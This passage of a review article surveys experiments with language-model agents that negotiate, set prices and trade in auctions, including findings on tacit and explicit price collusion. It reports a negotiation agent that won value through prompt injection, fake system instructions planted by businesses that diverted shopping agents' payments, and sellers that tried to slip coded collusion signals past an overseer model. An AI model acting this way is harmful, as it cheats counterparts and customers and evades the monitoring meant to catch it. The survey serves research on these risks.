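In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied negotiations closer to Maria's purchase. They collected 100 real products (electronics, vehicles and property), sampled 50, and had agents haggle over the price for up to 30 rounds. Both agents knew the retail price. Only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated, and only the buyer knew its budget. Zhu and colleagues used five budgets per product, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. At the lowest budget, no sensible deal exists, so the buyer should walk away.

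The nine models were o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen2.5 in its 7B and 14B sizes (7 and 14 billion parameters). Each model bought from and sold to every model, including itself, for a total of 20,250 negotiations. All nine are now old, and GPT-3.5 was already dated at the time.

Zhu and colleagues measured how much money a weaker model loses when it negotiates, using 39 cases in which every pairing they compared had reached a deal. Their baseline was two copies of DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with each other. A weaker model in the buyer's place paid 1.1% to 2.1% more, while one in the seller's place received 9.5% less on average (6.9% less with Qwen2.5-14B, 7.6% with Qwen2.5-7B and 14.1% with GPT-3.5).

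The percentages measure changes in price, so they understate how much of its profit the seller loses. Suppose the espresso shop pays $320 for a machine and would normally sell it for $377. A price 14% lower is about $324, which reduces the shop's profit from $57 to about $4. Expensive goods also get most of the weight in the averages. The mean payment was over $1.4 million, so the property deals largely determine the results.

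The seller's model affected the discount more than the buyer's throughout. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, the discount varied by only 2.6 points across buyer models, compared with 14.9 points across seller models when GPT-3.5 was the buyer.

GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit rate on the sales it completed, but it completed too few to earn a high total profit. GPT-4.1 combined good margins with frequent deals and earned 13.3 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5.

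### Errors that cost the principal money

Some losses came more from agents breaking their price limits than from being outbargained. As buyers, Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%. As sellers, the same two models went below the wholesale cost in 7.9% and 5.8% of cases. The other models broke these limits less often, but all of them did so at least once. The best bargainers were not always the best at staying within budget. o3 got the largest discounts but overspent in 2.7% of cases, compared with 0.4% for GPT-4o-mini.

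Some buyers also paid more than the retail price when their budget was above it. In the conversations that Zhu and colleagues examined, this often began with the seller asking about the budget. The buyer disclosed it, despite an instruction not to unless necessary, and the seller then aimed for that figure. Buyers with ample budgets also tended to accept the first price that fell within them. Average discounts were almost nine points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. If this carries over to real purchases, Maria would pay less by telling her agent that she had $340 rather than her full $400, but she would risk losing the machine.

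At the other extreme, some buyers with budgets too low for a deal kept asking for a lower price until the 30 rounds ran out, even after the seller had stated a firm minimum. This wastes computing time but doesn't spend the principal's money.

Liang and Xu told agents to refuse any contract that gave them an expected loss, then counted how often they agreed to one anyway. GPT-4o-mini's negotiations ended in such a contract 36.2% of the time and Qwen2.5-14B's 20.0%. The other seven models, all of which can work through a problem before answering, ranged from zero to 2.9%. GPT-4o-mini's poor result here is compatible with its good result on budgets, because checking a price against a budget means comparing two numbers, whereas Liang and Xu's buyer has to estimate how many units it will sell. In 109 of the 138 contracts with an expected loss, the buyer had agreed to pay more than its expected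 revenue. An ordinary program that recalculates the profit before an agent signs would catch these errors, and Liang and Xu recommend one for both sides when weaker models negotiate.

### One model, many instructions

The MIT negotiation competition isolated the effect of instructions by using GPT-4o-mini for every agent. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write a prompt that would bargain well in situations they had not seen. Each agent then met every other agent, in about 120,000 negotiations. (Liang and Xu cite a later count of 182,812 negotiations and 286 participants.)

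One of the three final tasks was the sale of a chair, where one side's gain is the other's loss. In the other two, a landlord negotiated with a tenant and a recruiter with a job candidate over several issues with assigned point values. The parties there could increase their combined points by giving way on issues that mattered less to them. Vaccaro and colleagues measured the value each agent claimed, the total value created, the number of turns, and how the other agent rated the experience in a questionnaire.

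GPT-4.5 scored every prompt for warmth and dominance. Warm agents, which thanked their counterparts and acknowledged their interests, reached agreement more often and earned more points in the negotiations with several issues. Among completed deals alone, warm agents earned less and dominant agents earned more, so the warm agents' advantage came from having fewer negotiations break down. Participants chose their own wording, so prompts that asked for warmth may also have differed in other useful ways, and the comparison can't separate those effects from the effect of warmth.

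The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, which means putting text in a message that the receiving model mistakes for an instruction. It got its counterparts to disclose their bargaining positions, then answered any offer worse than those positions with "how am I supposed to do that?", a question from a popular negotiation manual. Its counterparts' ratings placed it in the bottom 4% for satisfaction. The overall winner's prompt made it write down its aims, its walk-away price and the other side's likely priorities before it spoke, and told it to keep these notes secret. This agent reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed.

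The injection agent lost only because the organisers included satisfaction in the score. Vaccaro and colleagues studied single encounters, so no counterpart could refuse to deal with the agent again or warn others, and the satisfaction rating stood in for a reputation. The rating has some basis, since the agents' ratings correlated moderately with those of human counterparts (0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement), but we can only guess how much future business an agent would lose from a bad rating.

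### From two parties to many

*AgenticPay* (Liu, Gu and Song, February 2026) extended this kind of test to markets with several buyers, sellers and products. In its 111 tasks, which covered goods from used phones to businesses, each buyer had a secret maximum price and each seller a secret minimum. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B each played both sides of every task once. A deal required both agents to name the same price within 20 rounds.

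The joint score depends on how evenly the parties split the surplus. An even split in the first round scores 100, a 75/25 split scores 86, and each further round takes off 1%. The separate buyer and seller scores use each side's own share of the surplus in place of evenness.

| Model | Joint score, one buyer and one seller | Joint score, several of each | Buyer's score, one seller | Buyer's score, several sellers |
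|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.4 | 89.8 | 62.9 | 60.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.5 | 87.4 | 59.5 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.1 | 84.0 | 58.5 | 57.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 63.2 | 77.6 | 47.4 | 35.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.9 | 37.5 | 23.0 | 20.5 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the higher joint scores in larger markets to agents having more chances to find a suitable partner and to the alternatives encouraging reasonable offers. The buyers' scores fit this explanation poorly. If a second shop could sell Maria the same machine for $330, a careful buyer would use the competition between the shops to bring the price close to $330. Yet with all five models, a single buyer facing several sellers scored slightly lower than a buyer facing one. The differences are small for the three strongest models and, with one run per task, may be due to chance, but the scores show no gain from competition between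 sellers.

Buyers did worse than sellers overall. GPT-5.2's average score as a buyer was 58.5, which corresponds to a little over a quarter of the surplus. Liu and colleagues suspect that models have a general bias towards sellers, perhaps because they learn from more text about selling than about buying. GPT-5.2 also favoured the seller in Liang and Xu's experiment, but Qwen3-Max strongly favoured the buyer there, so the bias can't be universal.

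The wording of an agent's role also mattered here. When Claude Opus 4.5 played a "busy professional" buying from an aggressive seller, the joint score was 44.1, compared with 92.7 when the buyer was "budget-conscious" and faced the same seller. Liu and colleagues think the busy buyer conceded too early.

Llama-3.1-8B ran out of time in almost half its tasks. In 46% of these failures the two sides had come within five units of each other's price, so one more small concession would have closed the deal.

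### A market with search, offers and payment

The agents in these experiments start with a product and a counterpart, whereas a shopping agent has to find both. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents could search for businesses, message them and pay, while businesses' agents could reply and send itemised offers. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all fictional, dealing in either Mexican food or building work.

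Bansal and colleagues measured how well the market served customers by adding up each customer's gain, which is the value of the order minus the price paid. They valued an order at twice the average price of its items if it included everything the customer wanted, and at zero otherwise. For example, if a customer wants outdoor seating and two dishes that together cost $20 on average, getting everything for $18 is a gain of $22, while paying $18 at a restaurant without outdoor seating is a loss of $18.

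When the search tool returned the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total. Totals were lower with an ordinary keyword search, and increasing the number of results from three to a hundred reduced them by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (on its minimal reasoning setting) and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw.

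The way agents chose among offers may explain part of this decline. They took the first offer they received in 60% to 100% of cases, and often almost never took the third. Even GPT-4.1, in its most balanced result, took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. Taking the first of several equal offers saves the customer time at no loss, but the customer misses out if a better offer arrives a moment later. It also gives businesses a reason to spend money on fast replies instead of lower prices. The order of the search results, by contrast, made little difference to the stronger models.

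Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses cheat in their descriptions. These businesses invented awards and customer reviews, warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants, or inserted fake system instructions telling agents to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most tactics, although the most forceful fake instructions had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. With GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, fake instructions often diverted every payment to the cheating business. The two small models also paid more to businesses with invented awards or reviews. The market had no refunds or customer ratings, and agents did not learn from earlier purchases, so a restaurant could repeat a lie about an award to the next customer.

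## Experiments with pricing agents that cannot communicate

Agents in the bargaining experiments exchanged messages, but in most pricing experiments an agent can only post a price. It then learns how much it sold and usually what its rivals charged. If prices still end up high, an agreement in words can't be the reason.

This research began with much simpler programs. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had copies of a Q-learner compete in the two-seller market that Lee later extended to four sellers. A Q-learner keeps a table that estimates each price's long-run profit, given the most recent prices. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random, and it updates the table using the profit it makes. According to Lee, the programs learned to punish a price cut and then return to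 the high price.

Few shops could use such a program. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) point out in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that it needs long and costly training and that competitors can easily exploit it. A language model is already trained, so they tested whether one would reach high prices in the same market.

### What the agent reads each round

Fish and colleagues ran their main experiment in December 2023 and January 2024 with GPT-4. Two agents set prices at the same moment in each of 300 rounds. The model remembers nothing from one round to the next, so the prompt has to contain everything the agent needs. In each round it contains, in this order:

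1. an instruction to set prices that maximise the user's profit in the long run;
2. the cost of making one unit, and a price above which no customer will buy;
3. two short files, one for plans and one for insights, which the agent wrote in the previous round;
4. a record of the last 100 rounds, with the agent's own price, sales and profit and the competitor's price;
5. a form on which the agent writes its observations, then new versions of both files, and finally its price.

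The files are the agent's only memory beyond the 100 rounds. When GPT-4 was the only seller, it found the most profitable price in all 12 runs with the files, but in only 6 of 12 when Fish and colleagues erased them after every round.

The prompt leaves out the demand formula and the fact that the competitor is also a program, and it contains nothing about retaliation or price wars. With two sellers, the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92.

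### Two harmless-looking wordings

Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the opening instruction, running each 21 times. Both told the agent to explore many pricing strategies. The first also told it not to undermine profitability. The second suggested trying risky or aggressive options to gather data, and added that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales.

With the second wording, the average price over the last 50 rounds was 1.69, almost halfway from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The first wording produced even higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits close to the monopoly level. The remark about lower prices gave the agents no new information, since agents with either wording answered yes every time Fish and colleagues asked whether undercutting a competitor sells more. A shop owner could easily choose either text without suspecting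 that it would affect competition.

To make the agents less patient, Fish and colleagues rewrote the second wording to say that profit received sooner is always better than profit received later. The average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685, although the rewording should have affected it.

The language of the prompt may also matter. Neves and Bussmann (2026), in *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, tested Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and the Brazilian model Sabiá-3 in a market with a competitive price of $6 and a monopoly price of $8. Two Gemini agents with an English prompt had median prices of $6.80 and $6.20. With the same prompt in Portuguese, the medians were $7.10 and $7.00. Adding a sentence that encouraged the agents to explore prices "to obtain more profit" raised the medians to $7.30 in English and $8.30 in Portuguese. Neves and Bussmann report only runs they considered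 representative, so chance may account for some of these differences. Fish and colleagues' second wording also pushed agents to experiment, but it led to lower prices than their first.

### Testing the fear of a price war

To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues first read the agents' plans. Of 88,419 sentences, only 239 mentioned a price war, and nearly all of those were about avoiding one. About 60% of them came from agents given the first prompt wording, which produced the higher prices. But the reasons a model states may not be the ones that determine its price.

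Fish and colleagues therefore rewound each run to a point just before a pricing decision and replaced the agent's plans with a single sentence, for example one advising against sharp price drops because they might start a price war. They also emptied the insights file, so that it couldn't contradict the new plan, and let the model choose again. Over 3,024 repetitions, the price rose by 0.039 on average. Emptying the file could have changed prices by itself, but prices fell by 0.038 when they did the same with a plan to undercut the competitor, so the content of the plan does influence the price.

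However, the effect is small. Under the second wording, prices were about 0.22 above the competitive level, and the implanted warning added 0.058. Fear of price wars is therefore one cause among several, as Fish and colleagues also say.

The agents' actual retaliation was mild as well. When the competitor's price was ten cents lower, the agent's next price was on average about one cent lower under the first wording and about a fifth of a cent lower under the second. Such a weak response would hardly deter a seller who understood it, although these averages don't measure how an agent would react to an unusually deep cut.

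Sellers can also avoid competition by dividing products between them. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin et al., 2024) studied two firms that chose how much of two goods to produce. Each firm could make one of the goods more cheaply than the other firm could. According to Lee's summary, agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 came to divide the market without communicating, each withdrawing from the good that the other made more cheaply. Some specialisation saves costs and would happen under competition too, but withdrawal harms customers by leaving each good with a single seller.

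### Four providers in one market

In Fish and colleagues' main experiment, both sellers used the same model. Real competitors may buy pricing tools from different companies, so Lee combined four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash). Each was the cheapest its provider offered and ran at the lowest reasoning setting. Lee used a shortened version of Fish and colleagues' first wording of the prompt, without the instruction to explore. Each agent saw the last 20 rounds and its own previous plan and insight, each at most 40 words.

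Lee tested 11 combinations of four models. Four markets had four copies of one model, six had two copies each of two models, and one had all four models. Lee ran each combination 20 times, for 200 rounds each time, on 16 and 17 September 2026. The table gives averages for the last 50 rounds. The competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The buyers' index measures customers' gains on a scale where 0 is the monopoly level and 1 is the competitive level.

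| Sellers | Collusion index | Average price | Buyers' index | Runs with settled prices, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 0.21 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | −0.19 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 0.76 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | −0.11 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | −0.01 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 0.32 | 14 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 0.15 | 1 |
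| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 0.69 | 16 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 0.85 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 0.91 | 2 |
| All four models | 0.02 | 1.41 | 0.94 | 5 |

Four Claude sellers usually settled on a single price between 1.75 and 2.25 within 15 rounds and kept it. DeepSeek sellers undercut each other a cent at a time. In half the runs this brought the price close to the competitive level, and in the other half they stopped between about 1.60 and 2.20.

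The GPT market had the lowest collusion index but the highest prices, and its customers were worse off than under a cartel. In 14 of its 20 runs, prices drifted to between 2.80 and 3.20, and in two they fell below cost. The agents' plans contained no profit calculations, only a rule to stay near the other sellers' prices, so prices followed whichever seller had changed its price last.

### What happened when Lee mixed the models

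Mixed markets were slightly less collusive on average than markets with a single model (a collusion index of 0.31 against 0.40), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Which models were combined mattered more. Adding Gemini to a DeepSeek market raised the index from 0.24 to 0.73, whereas Claude and DeepSeek together reached only 0.33, less than the average of their separate markets.

Lee attributes this to each model's opening price and to when it stops changing its price. Every Gemini seller opened at exactly 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which both models almost stopped changing them. Because Gemini started higher, prices in its markets had usually come down less by then. In the market with all four models, the other three sellers pushed prices down against the single Gemini seller, and half of the runs ended near the competitive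 price.

GPT also kept the other models from settling. Prices settled in only 11 of the 100 runs that included it, compared with 102 of the 120 without it. The GPT sellers kept making small adjustments, and their rivals treated each one as meaningful.

The results for individual mixtures are less certain than the table suggests. Lee tested seven mixtures, which makes it more likely that some look significant by chance. After a correction for multiple tests, only the market with all four models still differed significantly from the corresponding single-model markets, and only on one of two statistical tests. The result for Gemini with GPT changed direction between the first and second day of the experiment.

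### Why raising the price paid least

In markets with two models, DeepSeek sellers earned more than Claude sellers, Claude sellers more than Gemini sellers, and all three more than GPT sellers. Gemini, the model that kept prices high, earned the least of the three that colluded.

In the market with Gemini and DeepSeek, for example, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. Under Lee's demand formula, a seller who is six cents cheaper than a rival gets about 27% more customers than that rival, and here its margin per sale is only 7% smaller. DeepSeek thus benefited from the high prices while losing fewer customers than Gemini did to keep them up. Gemini could have removed this advantage by matching DeepSeek's price, but after round 30 it responded to a new undercut by lowering its own price only 22% of the time.

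Economists call this price leadership, where one firm holds up the price and the others sell just below it. Leading can still be worthwhile, as the Gemini sellers' own collusion index in this market was 0.59, far higher than it would have been under competition.

Similar gaps appeared elsewhere. When Fish and colleagues paired agents using the two wordings, the agent with the first wording charged more and earned less. In one of Neves and Bussmann's markets, two Sabiá-3 agents had median prices of $7.01 and $8.90, and the one with the lower price made twice the profit.

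### Coordination or too little experimenting?

High prices don't prove that sellers are coordinating. Lee cites two studies of Q-learners, by Abada and Lambin (2023) and by den Boer and colleagues (2022), which showed that insufficient exploration can also produce high prices. Suppose a program tries a lower price twice, happens to do badly both times, and never tries it again. It will keep charging a high price without any threat from its rival, even though a lower one would earn more.

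Simple programs can take a very long time to learn to price competitively. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) let seven standard learning programs compete in pairs in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. Most pairs ended near the competitive price, but programs that learned only from their own profits typically took hundreds of thousands of rounds to get there, and some took millions. Anyone who had stopped the test after 2,000 rounds would have seen high prices and might have mistaken them for collusion.

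Some of Lee's results fit this explanation well. In four of the 20 runs with only Gemini sellers, prices stayed at the opening price of 3.00. Each seller earned about 0.034 per round, and would have earned about 0.49 if it alone had cut its price to 2.00. The agents called this a stable cooperative equilibrium, but a cartel would have lowered the price, and so would a seller that experimented a little. Across the study, a third of Gemini sellers and two fifths of Claude sellers never changed their price after round 30. High prices in these markets seem to have lasted mainly because sellers did not try lower ones.

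Other experiments are harder to explain by agents stopping their experiments too soon. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a model that works through a problem before answering. They wrote a value for d, the weight on next round's profit, into each agent's prompt. Two agents with d set to 0.95 settled at an average price of 1.80, while two with d set to zero settled at 1.47, the competitive price. If the agents had only stopped experimenting too soon, they should have got stuck at high prices in both cases. When the agent was the only seller, it also came within 1% of the most profitable price.

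The contrast with Fish and colleagues' failed attempt to make GPT-4 less patient may come from the wording. They told the model only that earlier profit is better, which is compatible with giving later profit a lot of weight, whereas a value of zero means that later profit doesn't count at all. The number may also work by triggering associations with economics textbooks, in which sellers with no interest in the future compete.

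*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) addresses the possibility that agents simply start with high prices and fail to lower them. Each agent's history began with prices within five cents of the competitive level, but a small DeepSeek-R1 model with 7 billion parameters still moved to collusive prices over 300 rounds.

Bichler and colleagues varied what the agents could see. An agent modelled on Fish and colleagues' design, which sees all of its rival's past prices, priced close to the monopoly level against a copy of itself. Prices fell most when the agent could not see the rival's prices or saw a summary instead of the round-by-round record. It made little difference whether the agent named one price or a set of prices with probabilities. Each version had only five runs and prices varied widely, but the results suggest that high prices depend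 on watching the rival.

One seller can help push prices up just by copying its rival's price, without any threat. In one of Bichler and colleagues' runs, the rival was a simple program that raised its price by one step after any sale and lowered it by one step after a round without sales. From the third round on, the language model agent matched the program's price. The two sellers then split the customers, so the program made a sale every round and kept raising its price. By round 21, both sellers had reached the highest price allowed.

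Too little experimentation therefore explains part of what Lee observed, but it can't easily explain why being patient or seeing the rival's prices makes such a difference.

### More sellers, and more varied ones

Economists expect collusion to become harder as the number of sellers grows. Keppo and colleagues tested this with two to five patient agents, in ten runs per market. They compared all the prices with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as more sellers join, so this comparison makes larger groups look more competitive than they were. The table instead uses benchmarks calculated from the demand formula for each number of sellers.

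| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 15% |

Keppo and colleagues report that prices rose by only 11% with four sellers and 3% with five. But measured against the right benchmark, four sellers raised prices by as large a percentage as two did. Three sellers reached the monopoly price almost exactly, although they might have settled on 2.00 just because it is a round number.

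Prices took longer to settle in larger groups. They settled after about 195 rounds with two sellers and about 542 with four, but had not settled after 1,000 rounds with five. (The price given for five sellers is the lowest in the last round, so it probably understates what customers paid.) Keppo and colleagues ended a run once prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds. Lee decided against a similar rule because in trial runs some markets changed course later.

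Keppo and colleagues also tested pairs of sellers that differed from each other. Pairing a patient agent with one that ignored the future reduced the price increase from 22% to 10%. The increase was 7% when only one agent could see its rival's past prices, and 2% to 8% when the rival was a Q-learner. Pairing the 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one left the increase almost unchanged at 21%, with the larger model leading and the smaller one following.

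This last result is the closest to Lee's experiment, in which the sellers had the same instructions and information but ran on different models. Lee also reports that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), who paired GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in a market like the one Lin and colleagues used, found about as much collusion between different models as between copies of one. Customers therefore seem to get little protection from sellers buying their software from different providers alone. Differences in the sellers' goals and information have lowered prices more.

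A seller's choice of pricing software also depends on how much the software earns. One of Bichler and colleagues' agents received summaries of its own results and revised its prices only every 25 rounds. It took 71–72% of the combined profit over 2,000 rounds against four standard learning programs, mostly by undercutting them. Its counterpart with the full price record set a high price against a program that calculated what every possible price would have earned. That program priced one or two steps lower and took 71% of the profit.

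### Stronger models and more reasoning

Lee's sellers ran on cheap models with reasoning at its lowest setting, and a stronger GPT model might not drift as GPT-5 nano did. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated their experiment using their first wording and GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship, with reasoning set to high. Over 21 runs, the average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The average profit was a little over 40% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. GPT-4 had come closer to monopoly profits with the same wording, but GPT-5.2 still charged far more than the competitive price.

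Keppo and colleagues confirmed their main findings with GPT-5 mini, a smaller reasoning model. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents* reports similar behaviour in DeepSeek-R1 models larger than the one in its main experiment. In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025) turned the two-seller market into a standard test and found that a range of models, including Claude and Gemini, set high prices, though to varying degrees.

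Reasoning doesn't prevent high prices, but these experiments don't show whether it raises or lowers them. GPT-5.2 differs from GPT-4 in much more than its reasoning, and Lee's sellers differ from Keppo and colleagues' in their prompts as well as their models. A better test would run one model in the same market with reasoning switched on and off. It would show, for instance, whether a Gemini seller with reasoning switched on would still charge 3.00 after 200 rounds.

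## Experiments with agents that can communicate

A seller that can only post prices can invite its rivals to charge more only by raising its own price and waiting. If it can also send messages, it can propose a price, give a reason and ask for an answer. Economists call such messages cheap talk because they cost nothing to send and aren't binding. For example, an ice-cream vendor can promise to charge $5 and then charge $4.

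*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) cites Fonseca and Normann's (2012) finding that people who can talk to each other keep up collusive agreements even where theory rules them out. In theory, cheap talk shouldn't help a cartel whose members know when the game will end. No one can be punished for cheating in the last round, so everyone undercuts. Cooperating in the round before then brings no later benefit, so everyone undercuts in that round too, and so on back to the first. Language models learn from what people write, so they might keep up such agreements as people do.

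### Sellers who can talk in a double auction

In a double auction, buyers post bids and sellers post asks at the same time, and a trade takes place when a bid is at least as high as an ask. Many stock exchanges work this way. In the auctions described here, the price is the midpoint between the bid and the ask.

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, set up a double auction in July 2025 with five sellers and five buyers of an unnamed metal. Each lot cost its seller $80 and was worth $100 to any buyer, and each agent could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds. The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In ten sessions the sellers could send each other one message per round, and in ten others they could not. The prompt didn't suggest using the messages to fix prices.

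Sellers who could send messages kept their asks above $90 on average, and the asks drew closer together over time. Without messages, asks stayed above $90 only for about the first ten rounds. Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price, but this benchmark is weak. With five lots for sale and five buyers who want one each, any price between $80 and $100 clears the market. An ask of $93 could therefore come from a seller bargaining hard alone rather than from collusion. The comparison between sessions with and without messages doesn't depend on the benchmark.

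| Sellers' situation | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Lots sold, of 150 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 | 80 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| Messages and an overseer | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| Messages and pressure from the CEO | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| Messages, overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

The last column is a rough estimate because it divides the total profit by the average profit per lot. It suggests that messages raised the price by less than $3 but cut sales by almost half. The sellers held out for more than the buyers would pay and earned less than sellers who couldn't talk. Buyers were also worse off, mainly because they bought less. With ten sessions of each kind, the margins of error overlap for both price and profit, so the evidence for higher asks is stronger.

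### A demanding boss and a watchful regulator

In some sessions the sellers' prompt ended with a message from the company's chief executive, which said that management was scoring the average price of each agent's sales and that an agent without healthy margins would be "decommissioned". The average trade price rose to $96.26, well outside the margin of error.

Agrawal and colleagues describe this as collusion that starts sooner and goes further. The scoring is a simpler explanation, which they partly concede. An agent scored on its average price does better with one sale at $97 than with ten at $90, so each seller had a reason to hold out for a high price whatever the others did.

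In other sessions, a second model, the overseer, read all the sellers' messages and rated them from 1 (no collusion) to 4. The sellers knew about the overseer, and their prompt threatened them with the loss of their trading licence. After a rating of 4, they could send no more than five characters at a time. Prices fell to $86.24, clearly lower than in sessions with messages but no overseer. Some sellers still tried to signal with single symbols, and one planned a message that would seem open to sharing information "without signaling collusion or price fixing".

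When the sellers had both the overseer and the chief executive's message, prices were as high as with the message alone. A firm that tells its agents to obey the law and also sets them a high margin target should probably expect them to prioritise the target, at least with GPT-4.1.

The choice of model made less difference. GPT-4.1 sellers traded at $91.44 on average and Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers at $88.63. A group of three GPT-4.1 and two Claude sellers traded at $89.37 and made the most profit. All these differences are within the margin of error. The GPT-4.1 sellers made $603 in this comparison, against $451 in the first experiment with the same instructions. The main change was that Claude now played some of the buyers, so the buyers' model may matter as much as the sellers'.

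### Can a model recognise a cartel?

Agrawal and colleagues also report that sellers tried to coordinate more when they could talk. They base this on ratings by GPT-4.1-mini, which read each seller's private notes in each round and scored them from 1 to 4. To check the ratings, they had the model score 500 rounds ten times each, and it gave nearly the same scores every time. This shows that the ratings are consistent, but they could still be consistently too high or too low. Only people reading the same notes could check whether the scores are right.

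*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) illustrates how a count of coordinating messages can mislead. Two traders running on the small model Qwen3-8B could exchange short messages, and GPT-5.4-mini labelled 300 of them, finding coordination in 71%. But 44% of the messages proposed trading more, the opposite of holding back. Another 25% proposed trading less, and most of these were remarks such as "V is zero. Let's stay neutral", sent when a trader's best choice was to trade little anyway.

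*Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, an informal test posted on the forum LessWrong, depends much more heavily on such a judge. The post, which also appears under the title *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, describes auctions with three buyers and three sellers over eight rounds. Agents submitted sealed offers and could message anyone or nobody. Their only goal was to maximise total profit. The prompt called each agent "solely" an execution algorithm and left risk checks to another system, which may have made legal concerns seem outside the agent's role.

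Many sellers proposed price floors. One wrote to another, "Let's set all asks at 63 next cycle". A seller running on o4-mini suggested that the sellers take turns asking the lowest price. It would ask 79 while the others asked 80 or more, and the next seller would take its turn in the following round. OpenAI's o3 then used the logs to give each game an "illegality score" out of 10. The share of games that scored 7 or more was 75% for Grok 4, 71% for DeepSeek-R1, 62% for o4-mini and 51% for o3 itself. It was 39% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 36% for Claude Opus 4, 23% for GPT-4o and 19% for Grok 3, the lowest of the 13 models.

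The messages are worth taking seriously because they plainly propose fixed prices without any hint from the prompts. The percentages are much less reliable. The judge was also one of the contestants, and the post gives no number of games per model, no human check of the scores and no competitive price for comparison. It also can't show that customers paid more, since other sellers may ignore a proposed price floor.

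Some of the judge's high scores look like plain mistakes. When sellers could not message each other, Claude Opus 4 agreed with a buyer that it would ask 40 and the buyer would bid 64, so that they would trade at 52. The judge scored this 9 out of 10. The agreement may break the rules of a sealed auction, but a buyer and a seller who settle on a price between their offers are doing what Maria's agent and the shop's agent are supposed to do.

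### Price floors and public price lists

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a more direct test of what a private channel adds. Between three and eight sellers competed on price. Each had a wholesale cost of 10 and was instructed to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, the sellers had explicitly agreed on price floors by round 3. In the first round, one agent had already pointed out that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to divide the market into niches.

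Anthropic then removed all direct communication. The agents could still see a public board of listings, and they matched each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion too. The result fits the findings of Lee and of Fish and colleagues, whose agents could only watch prices. But identical prices alone don't prove collusion, because sellers of identical goods who compete fiercely also end up with identical prices, just above cost. Customers would benefit if the agents matched at 10.01 but not at 15, and Anthropic doesn't report the price they chose. It also doesn't name the models or give the number of runs for this game, so it's hard to generalise from how quickly the agents agreed.

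Agents that can message each other don't always collude. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, had three sellers compete for ten rounds in a market where the cheapest seller made the sale. Each could send the others a message with its price. The sellers' cost was 10, and the researchers counted a run as collusive if prices rose over the ten rounds or stayed at 15 or more. Sellers colluded in one of five runs with a plain prompt, and in none of five when the prompt also advised them to value long-term returns. When the researchers added a patient, long-term personality, sellers colluded in three of five runs. If the personality made no difference, all three collusive runs in the last two groups would still fall in the same group about one time in six.

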